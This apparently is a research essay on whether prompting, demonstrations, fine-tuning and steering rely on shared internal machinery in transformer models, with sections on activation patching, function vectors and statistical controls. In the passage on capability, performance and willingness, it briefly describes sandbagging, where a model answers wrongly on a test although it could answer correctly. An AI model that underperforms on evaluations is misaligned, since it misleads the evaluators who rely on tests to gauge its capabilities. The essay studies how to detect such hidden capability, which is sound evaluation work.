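# Do Different Ways of Eliciting a Capability Use the Same Internal Machinery?

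## Four ways to elicit a capability, and what sharing machinery could mean

Capability elicitation is the part of AI testing that tries to bring out the best a model can do. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and in doing so it picks up abilities that its developers never listed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that developers and users keep discovering new ones even years after a large model's training. An ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting is a latent capability, and elicitation is any procedure meant to make the model show it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats elicitation as central to its work. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI warns that testers who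 skip it may badly underestimate what a model can do and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find a certain kind of software flaw. She writes a careful instruction, then adds worked examples to the prompt, then trains the model on a few hundred solved cases, and it fails each time. The model may lack the ability. Or all three methods may depend on one internal mechanism for setting up the task, and that mechanism may never connect with the ability. The scores would look the same in both cases, but in the second, three failures would be little stronger evidence of inability than one.

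Evaluators have long accepted that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace and gives the usual reason: a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort spent trying to elicit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the parallel point about harm, that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, and calls for ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities. The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. Ten more hours on a method that shares a weak point with the last one may add very little, but to tell whether two methods share a weak point, we first have to define "share". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists a similar open problem: whether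 the claim that a model uses the same capability on two different tasks can be made precise. Much the same difficulty arises when two methods are used on one task.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

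Because layers only ever add, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) are blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point, takes the weighted average of a vector read from each, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. If the input is "Egypt:", the model predicts the next token at the colon, so some head has to bring information about Egypt there.

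Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it. The stream also has many dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces (independent sets of directions) without affecting each other. Two unrelated signals can therefore travel through the same layer.

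The other distinction is between weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Activations, which include the residual stream, are numbers the model computes for each prompt. All prompts trivially use the same machinery, since they run through the same layers with the same weights. The more interesting question is which parts affect the answer. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task, and two prompts can depend on different circuits in the same unchanged model.

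### One task, four methods

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) open *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* with a simple task, naming a country's capital. A model that sees only "Egypt:" might write about pyramids or population, so the evaluator has to get it to name the capital instead.

She can give an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by "Egypt:". Or she can give demonstrations, which is called few-shot prompting: "Japan: Tokyo", "Chile: Santiago", "France: Paris", then "Egypt:". The second prompt doesn't mention capitals and shares only the query with the first, but we would expect the same answer to both. Both methods change the model's input but not its weights.

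Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, she collects pairs of countries and capitals and trains the model to give the capital when it sees only the country name. After each batch, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. She can adjust every weight or, to save computing power, train a small add-on and freeze the rest. Afterwards, the model should answer "Cairo" when given only "Egypt:".

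Steering works on the activations. While the model processes "Egypt:", she adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

One way to get a steering vector is to subtract the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt, such as a question about currencies from the same question about capitals. Another is to compute a function vector. The evaluator runs the model on many demonstration prompts for the task, records the outputs of a small set of influential attention heads at the last position, averages each head's output over the prompts and sums the averages. Davidson and colleagues extend this method to instructions. Both methods derive the vector from prompted runs, which makes it doubtful that steering and prompting are independent attempts.

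In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe the model's behaviour as a path across a landscape. Prompting changes the starting point, fine-tuning reshapes the ground, and steering deflects the path partway along. They also note that an evaluator can restore the original model by removing a prompt or steering vector, while fine-tuning is hard to undo.

That difference affects which system a test result describes. Mahran points out that if the test subject is the bare model, a new prompt is just another input, whereas fine-tuning produces a different agent. If the test subject is the whole deployed system, including its prompt template, then a new template also produces a different system. Either choice of test subject is valid, but applying a finding about the fine-tuned model to the original requires further argument.

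AISI also counts tools, repeated attempts, and programs that guide a model through many steps as elicitation techniques, but these mostly add something around the model. Instructions, demonstrations, fine-tuning and steering all act on a single pass through the network, and each has to affect the activations before it can affect the answer. So it makes sense to ask whether the four methods use the same internal machinery to produce that answer.

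### The same answer, the same selection, the same execution

"These methods use the same machinery" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that they produce the same output. A stronger claim is that they share task selection, the part of the computation that determines which task the model performs. A different claim is that they share task execution, the part that works out the answer once the task is selected. In the capitals example, selection is whatever sets the task as naming a country's capital, and execution is whatever gets from Egypt to Cairo.

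Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, put the split into symbols for the case of demonstrations. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the whole transformer. Their proposal is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here A condenses the demonstrations S into a vector θ without using the query x, and f applies the rule that θ encodes to x without going back to S. This split is a hypothesis about how models work. Attention can reach both S and x at every layer, so a model might well blend the two jobs throughout.

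The notation also covers the other methods. For an instruction I, θ = B(I), where B is whatever process reads instructions. Steering skips A and B and inserts something intended to have the same effect as θ. Fine-tuning replaces f with a new function, and may make θ unnecessary if the new weights make the model answer every bare country name with its capital.

In these terms, "the same selection" is ambiguous. It could mean that A and B run through the same attention heads, or only that they arrive at the same θ, regardless of which heads they use. Their processing can't be completely identical, because the two prompts contain different words and so the earliest steps must differ somewhat.

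Suppose the instruction works because certain heads carry information from the word "capital" to the final position. The demonstrations don't contain that word, so other heads would have to infer the relation from the pairs Japan and Tokyo, and Chile and Santiago. Both groups of heads could still write the same signal to the residual stream, and later layers would then look up Egypt's capital in the same way. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes this look-up as a function call, in which attention heads pass the country as an argument to a function that returns its capital. In this case, switching from instructions to demonstrations could help an evaluator if the model had failed to select the task, but not if the look-up itself had failed.

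Two methods can also both produce "Cairo" without sharing either part. If the demonstrations include "Egypt: Cairo", the model can copy the answer without using geography or the notion of a capital. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes between a capital the model has memorised and one it takes from the prompt. A crude steering vector might only raise the score of the token "Cairo", in which case the model would also answer "Cairo" for Peru. A fine-tuned model might have stored its training pairs one by one, in connections that the older look-up never used, and it would then fail on countries missing from the training set.

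Illustrating the reverse combination, shared selection with separate execution, requires a slightly harder question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence and go directly to Austin. Both routes answer a question about capitals. A model could use both at once, and one elicitation method could rely on the first while another relies on the second.

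A single component can help both to select the task and to carry it out. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "mixed heads", which attend to both the subject of a question (Egypt) and the relation (capital of). The process can also be divided differently. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates recognising the set of possible answers from picking the right one for the query, which is close to selection and execution but not identical. Overlap can also be partial. Two methods might share a third of their important heads, or use different heads that write in the same direction. Anyone claiming that two methods use the same machinery therefore has to specify which part they mean and at what level of detail, and support the claim by testing more than the model's output.

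Capitals are a convenient example, but they may make selection and execution look easier to separate than they are in harder tasks. Hendel and colleagues studied only simple tasks with one-token answers and acknowledged that harder ones might need more than one task vector. A model breaking into a computer network has to choose a new subtask every few steps, so it would alternate between selection and execution throughout.

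### Capability, performance and willingness

A wrong answer about Egypt can have causes other than ignorance. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. Just as a child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstood the wording, a model may fail a test because it cannot produce the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

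*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes the same point with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It criticizes language model researchers for worrying almost exclusively about the cheat. For someone estimating danger, the anxious student is the bigger concern, because a model that fails a test despite having the capability looks safer than it is. A capability, then, is something a model can do reliably, across many countries and not just Egypt, under some conditions that do not give it the answer. That last requirement is important but hard to apply to fine-tuning, because training can teach a skill as well as reveal one.

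Every test measures a model's performance in a particular set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited those capabilities. For example, if a model doesn't name capitals when given two prompts, an evaluator can report that result for those prompts, but can't conclude that the model is unable to name capitals.

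Willingness is a separate matter. Here it means how readily a model uses an ability when a prompt calls for it, which need not imply any inner life. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* distinguishes "capabilities failures", where the model lacks the ability, from "alignment failures", where it has the ability but the test did not correctly invoke it. Alignment failures include cases where a model misreads the request, refuses it, or gives a wrong answer although it could have given the right one. Evaluators call the last case sandbagging when it happens on a test.

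These cases can differ internally even when the model scores zero in all of them. A misread request is a failure of selection. A refusal might be one too, if the model settles early on refusing and never looks up the capital. Or the model might retrieve Cairo and represent it in the residual stream before a later component suppresses it. Clearer demonstrations could help a model that misread the request, but might not help one that suppresses its answer.

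## Choosing a test for shared computation

An evaluator can test whether two elicitation methods share machinery by comparing the model's answers, comparing its activations, or changing its activations and checking whether the answers change. Answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. Activations are more informative, but only an intervention can show that a component affects the output, and interventions can also mislead.

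### Comparing answers

Suppose an evaluator puts 100 questions to a model twice, once with an instruction and once with demonstrations. Each method gets 60 right, with this overlap:

| | Demonstrations right | Demonstrations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction right** | 57 | 3 |
| **Instruction wrong** | 3 | 37 |

The methods agree on 94 questions. Two unrelated methods with 60% accuracy would also agree fairly often: both would be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%, which makes 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

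kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.875

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Question difficulty alone could produce the 0.875 here, so this high value is not by itself strong evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose 54 questions are so easy that any working method solves them, 34 are so hard that every method fails, and each method has an independent 50% chance on the other 12. On average, both methods will solve 3 of those 12, both will miss 3, and each will solve 3 that the other misses. That gives exactly the table above, even though the two methods have only the questions in common.

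Within those 12 questions, kappa is zero. So the evaluator should calculate kappa separately for questions of similar difficulty, using other models' results to estimate difficulty. She should also measure how closely a completely different model agrees with the instructed one. If that agreement is 0.85, her 0.875 mostly reflects the questions.

Wrong answers are often more informative than right ones, because there are more ways to be wrong. If each question has three wrong options, two methods that err at random will pick the same one on about 12 of the 37 questions they both miss. Thirty matches would need another explanation, such as a shared look-up that returns the same false fact. But different computations can also produce the same common mistake, so a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital without using a shared look-up.

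The evaluator can also check whether combining methods helps. The instruction and the demonstrations solve 63 questions between them, three more than either solves alone. But if the toss-ups are random from run to run, running the instruction twice would also add three, so the fair comparison is with two attempts at one method. The evaluator could instead put the instruction and demonstrations in one prompt, but if the score doesn't rise, the methods may share a bottleneck, or the remaining questions may be beyond the model.

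Testing on new inputs is better at revealing differences in computation than at confirming that it is shared. If a fine-tuned model fails on countries outside its training set and the instructed model doesn't, their computations must differ. If both succeed, that is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, since two separate mechanisms can both generalise.

### Comparing activations

The simplest comparison takes the activation vector at the same layer and position under each method and measures the angle between the two:

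cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In spaces with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) puts the chance level there at about 0.03. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore well above chance, but one vector still accounts for only 9% of the other's squared length. High values can also mislead. Two prompts may have similar activations just because both are in English and end in a colon, so the evaluator should also measure the cosine between prompts for different tasks.

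Cosine similarity will miss a match if two methods encode the same information in different directions. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the distances between activations, which stay the same if all the activations are rotated together. The evaluator runs 50 countries through each method, lists the distance between every pair of countries' activations, and correlates the two lists. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, applied this analysis to six models and found that prompts change the distances to suit the task. For example, when the prompt asks about emotion, stories that express the same emotion move closer together.

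A comparison that ignores rotation can miss differences that affect later layers, which read from particular directions. Two methods could produce identical distances, but later layers might be able to use the activations from only one of them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore added a causal test. They fitted maps from one prompt's activations to another's, replaced the activations with their mapped versions on new stimuli, and ran the rest of the model. Maps that only shift, rotate and uniformly rescale accounted for much of the change in activations and improved the answers somewhat, but only an affine map, which can also mix dimensions, nearly restored the target prompt's pattern of distances. So the simpler maps explained most of the variance but missed some of what mattered for the task.

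Intrinsic dimension is cruder still. It estimates how many independent numbers you would need to locate a point within a cloud of activations. One estimator, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the cloud has dimension d, then

share of points with a ratio above μ = μ^(−d)

Half the points have a ratio above 2 in one dimension, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) found higher intrinsic dimension with demonstrations than after fine-tuning, across four models and eight datasets, but it cites concurrent work that found the reverse. I would not put much weight on either result here, since unrelated mechanisms can easily produce point clouds of the same dimension. The study's demonstration prompts also varied in both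 the examples and the question, and varying the examples may itself have added dimensions.

A more basic limit of all these measures is that they can detect a match in activations that don't affect the output. For example, a toy network from Makelov and colleagues turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. The first value always equals the input but doesn't affect the output. If two elicitation methods produced the same first value, that match would have no bearing on the answer.

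### Changing activations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three passes through the model. For the capitals task, it could work like this:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, a set of country–capital demonstrations ending in "Japan:", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a destination prompt, a set of country–currency demonstrations ending in "Egypt:". It should answer "pound".
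3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as an attention head's output at the final colon, with its saved value.
4. See which answers have become more likely, and repeat for other components.

The head carried the choice of task if "Cairo" becomes more likely, and a finished answer if "Tokyo" does. The two prompts should end in different countries to distinguish these cases. If both ended in "Egypt:", copying the whole residual stream from a late layer would produce "Cairo" because the model had already computed that answer, and any two methods would appear to share task selection.

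The choice of prompts also determines which part of the computation the test examines. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts of the model that determine which attribute it recalls, while changing the Colosseum to the Louvre locates the parts that process the landmark. In our terms, the evaluator varies the task to study selection and the country to study execution.

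To measure the effect, Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for another. Suppose Cairo minus pound is −2 on the currency prompt, +4 on a capitals prompt that ends in "Egypt:", and +1 after patching. The patch has moved the model halfway:

effect = (patched − unpatched) / (target − unpatched) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

Patching can run in either direction. Copying activations from a working run into a failing one ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the failing run into the working one ("noising") tests whether the activations it replaces were necessary for that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

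Ablation tests whether an activation is necessary for a task by replacing it with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measuring how much performance drops. It is less precise, because a head that helps the model process English will seem important for naming capitals. If ablating ten heads ruins the task under both an instruction and demonstrations, the evaluator should check whether it also ruins unrelated tasks.

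A more direct way to compare two methods is to transfer a vector from one to the other. The evaluator could derive a function vector from demonstrations of naming capitals and add it to a run without demonstrations. If the model then names capitals, its later layers can use the signal, which supports the idea that different methods arrive at a common θ. This result wouldn't show that an instruction would produce the same signal, or that the same heads would write it.

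Fine-tuning changes the weights, so testing for shared computation means patching activations between two models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that copies a component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the same component of the original. If that improves the original's performance, the two models must encode the relevant information in compatible ways. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because training may have changed the encoding but left the procedure much the same.

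### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to the residual stream will change the output. A steering test therefore needs random vectors of equal length for comparison, and preferably vectors for other tasks as well. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran both controls on two open-weight models, a Llama and a Qwen. They scored each vector's effect relative to that of a large patch from a correct prompt. In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.82 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, a vector for a different task scored above 0.6, while the task's own vector scored 0.54. A random vector scored 0.18 in Qwen, so a random control alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to the task's vector.

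A vector's length matters as well as its direction. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural length, they did almost nothing. An evaluator who tests only the longer vectors might find an effect that ordinary prompting never produces.

Claims about components need a matched control too. Prakash and colleagues compared their circuit with ten random sets of attention heads, which had the same number of heads as the circuit at each token position. The random sets scored close to zero. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell whether the particular heads matter or whether any set of that size would score as well.

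Researchers also tune an intervention by choosing the layer, strength and attention heads, and sometimes by running an optimiser to find the best direction. They should make these choices on one set of questions and report results on another. New questions in the same format may not be enough. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that a search trained on only a few names overfit.

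Scoring needs similar care. A logit difference can rise because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, so a patch that only damages the model may look like a success. Accuracy can miss a large shift that doesn't quite change the answer. Both usually cover only one token. Janapati and Ji, for example, marked an answer correct if its first token was the most probable of the options. One-token scoring might give a steered model credit for starting with "Cairo" even if it continues with nonsense, and no credit for starting with "The capital" even if it goes on to answer correctly. Cheng and Kriegeskorte let their models write full answers, then scored separately whether the text addressed the right attribute and whether it was correct. Tasks like finding a software flaw need something like this, because no single token is the answer.

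### Why separate machinery can look shared

Researchers often patch just one direction within an activation, because a component may carry several signals at once. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can create a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In their toy network, the output is twice the second hidden value plus the third. An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching from the second run into the first, only along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as in the second run, but the change comes from the second hidden value, which is 0 in both unpatched runs.

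After the patch, the network behaves as though its input were 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The first value differs between runs but has no effect on the output, while the second can affect the output but is normally zero. Patching along a direction that combines these two values uses the difference in the first to make the second nonzero, which changes the output.

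The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as one where Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, where the next word should be "Mary". Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in one MLP layer that would make the model favour "John", and found one that cut the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer made the model slightly more confident in "Mary".

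A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference in most cases. The reduction was still 127.5% with the part that the relevant later heads don't read removed. Patching the full residual stream gave 123.6%. An evaluator who finds that one direction mediates two elicitation methods should run both checks before concluding that the methods share it.

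### Why shared machinery can look separate

Redundancy is the simplest reason ablation can miss shared computation. Suppose either of two heads can select the capitals task, and demonstrations activate both but an instruction activates only one. Ablating the shared head would break the instruction but leave the demonstrations working, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that demonstrations don't use it. Some heads also become active only when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

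Changing one component at a time can't fully solve this. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference under an instruction may not add 0.5 under demonstrations, when the heads before it are doing something else. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much single patches can miss when a cubic polynomial describes the mechanism and the connections between components are idealised as linear. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients and single patches determine at most 7, leaving at least 30% undetermined. With five components, single patches determine at most 16 of 56 coefficients, leaving at least 71% undetermined.

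In real models, Kadu and colleagues found that these interactions were always at least partly visible when they patched one component at a time. But in 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible when they patched both components together. As a direct check, they took two heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, measured the later head's effect, changed the earlier head, and measured the later head's effect again. It changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. So single measurements can carry over, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

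Low cosine similarity can mislead in the same direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derived steering vectors for five traits, such as formality, in two different ways. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but classifiers that scored the generated text found differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation at most. Their explanation uses the matrix J, which gives the effect of a small change in activations on the output scores. If J sends some vector w to zero, then

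J(v + w) = Jv

and v and v + w have the same effect however different they look.

This argument holds only for small changes, and J varies from prompt to prompt. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream that every later component ignores, and found none at the layer they studied. Exact equivalence may therefore be rare, though near-equivalence could still be common. The steering experiment compared the two steered outputs with each other, so the difference would also be small if neither vector did much. Even so, a low cosine similarity between a vector from instructions and one from demonstrations isn't enough to show that they work differently.

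Circuits are also unstable, because they change with the data sample used to find them. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the data for three standard tasks and found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for the same task in the same model. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

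The analyst's settings can affect the results much more than the random seed does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared 7,561 defensible analyses of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and a kappa of 0.015 indicated that the circuits were functionally uncorrelated, while the seed made almost no difference to the conclusions. Some of the low overlap must come from comparing circuits of different sizes, since a 10-connection circuit wholly inside a 200-connection one overlaps it by only 5%. Still, an evaluator who analyses instructions with one set of settings and demonstrations with another could easily mistake the effect of the settings for a difference between the methods.

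Wording is a more awkward problem, because instructions and demonstrations can't be worded identically. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits much less, with an overlap of 0.80. However, they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, and they built each circuit from a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues built one for each sentence.

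Better methods may remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues' scoring method produces circuits that are at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's, and often more stable. In image-recognition models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 seeds. Comparing learned features instead of heads and connections does not avoid the instability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93% of features matched between seeds in a dictionary of only 15 features, but cites about 30% for large dictionaries.

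The result also depends on whether the test compares individual connections or their combined signal. When *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled the examples used to find two circuits, the connections overlapped by 0.58 and 0.77, while the steering vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. The individual connections changed, but their combined signal hardly did. At either level, the evaluator needs to know how much one method's results vary before comparing it with another. If the circuits for two differently worded sets of demonstrations share 55% of their connections, a 50% overlap between the circuits for demonstrations and an instruction is little evidence of separate machinery.

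## Comparing instructions with demonstrations

Instructions and demonstrations both work through the prompt alone, so they seem more likely to share machinery than any other pair of methods. Most research on this pair is about task selection, and it began with demonstrations. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues took the activation at the final separator of a demonstration prompt (such as the colon after "Egypt"), copied it into a run without demonstrations, and found that the model still often performed the task. They called this activation a task vector.

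Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried something similar with antonyms. They averaged the last token's activations over many demonstration prompts, then added that average to the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, as it processed a single new word. The model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger signal, they looked for the attention heads that bring information about the task to the last token and used only those.

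### How to build a function vector

For the capitals task, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on demonstration prompts that it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations to make uninformative prompts, such as "Japan: Santiago", "Chile: Paris", "France: Tokyo", "Egypt:".
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The gain in the correct answer's probability is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

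CIE = P(Cairo | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(Cairo | shuffled prompt)

4. Do this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs on the capitals task to get its function vector.

If replacing a head raises the probability of Cairo from 0.30 to 0.36, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 20 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024. They used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks.

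They added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks with no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. After a phrase like 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

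Adding the function vector in late layers had much less effect than adding it in earlier layers. If the vector only raised the scores of certain words, it should work in late layers too, so it probably triggers a computation that the layers after it carry out. Function vectors are therefore mainly useful for studying how a model selects a task. This result doesn't show whether adding one recreates a state that prompting would produce.

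### Extending the method to instructions

An instruction contains no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues used three other kinds of uninformative prompt. The first kind was strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, most of which look like gibberish. The second was fragments of Wikipedia text similar to the instruction in length and probability, such as "A major German defensive position" for the instruction "Country to capital city correlation". The third was instructions for other tasks, such as "English to German dictionary lookup".

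A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, inferred each task from worked examples and generated about 200 short instructions and 200 long ones for it. The researchers kept the five that worked best for each model and task. They tested 12 Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the simple tasks from the earlier work, such as translating a word, forming a plural or picking the fruit from a list. They averaged each head's score over both instruction lengths and all three kinds of uninformative prompt, then built the function vectors from the 20 highest-scoring heads.

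The method worked. With no instruction or examples in the prompt, adding an instruction function vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves gave 83% in the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 85% in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, so the vectors reproduce much of an instruction's effect, but not all of it. The main failure was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where a third of the way through the layers seems to be a poor place to add the vector. ("Base" models have only learned to predict text, while "post-trained" ones have had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.)

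### How much overlap is seven heads out of twenty?

Davidson and colleagues then compared the top 20 heads for demonstrations with the top 20 for instructions. The lists shared 7 heads in both versions of the 3B model and 4 in both versions of the 8B model. To judge these numbers, suppose that each list were a random choice from all the heads in the model. Each of the 20 heads on one list would have a 20-in-672 chance of being on the other list in the 3B model, and a 20-in-1,024 chance in the 8B model:

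| Model | Attention heads | Shared by chance | Actually shared | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 × 24 = 672 | 20 × 20 / 672 ≈ 0.6 | 7 | about 1 in 2.5 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4 | 4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

The two lists share 10 to 12 times as many heads as expected by chance, which rules out two wholly separate mechanisms. But 13 of the 20 heads on each list in the 3B model, and 16 of 20 in the 8B model, are missing from the other list. This rules out a single set of heads that is mainly responsible for handling both kinds of prompt.

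Random choice among all heads is a weak baseline, because influential heads cluster in certain layers. If both lists were drawn at random from the same third of the layers, the expected overlap would triple, to about 1.8 heads in the 3B model and 1.2 in the 8B model. The observed overlap is still well above that.

The figures of 7 and 4 may also understate the sharing. A cut-off at 20 treats the head ranked 21st as if it did nothing. The two searches also use baselines that lack different information. Shuffled demonstrations still show that the answers are cities, so a head that signals "answer with a city" is already active in the baseline run and scores low. The same head could score highly in the search with instructions, because the baseline there is a Wikipedia fragment that gives no such hint. GPT-J still got 39.1% right on shuffled prompts in the earlier study, which suggests that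 these prompts retain a lot of information.

The instruction lists changed little with the instructions' length or the kind of baseline, so random variation in the search is less of a worry for them. But Davidson and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they don't report how much demonstration lists differ when the examples or formats change. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from switching from demonstrations to instructions.

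### Swapping the heads and the prompts

A function vector depends on which heads the researchers select and which prompts they use to record those heads' outputs. Davidson and colleagues took the heads that mattered most for instructions and recorded their outputs on demonstrations, then did the reverse. Both kinds of mixed vector performed worse than the matched ones, but instruction heads recorded on demonstrations usually lost less accuracy than demonstration heads recorded on instructions. Vectors built from heads with negligible or negative scores did no better than adding no vector, so the choice of heads matters.

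The heads' causal scores show a similar asymmetry. These are for the post-trained 8B model:

| | Score on demonstrations | Score on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads found with demonstrations** | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| **Heads found with instructions** | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads score 0.0037 on demonstrations, about twice the demonstration heads' score on instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions rely on heads that contribute a little to learning from demonstrations, while the heads that matter most for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. They suggest that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

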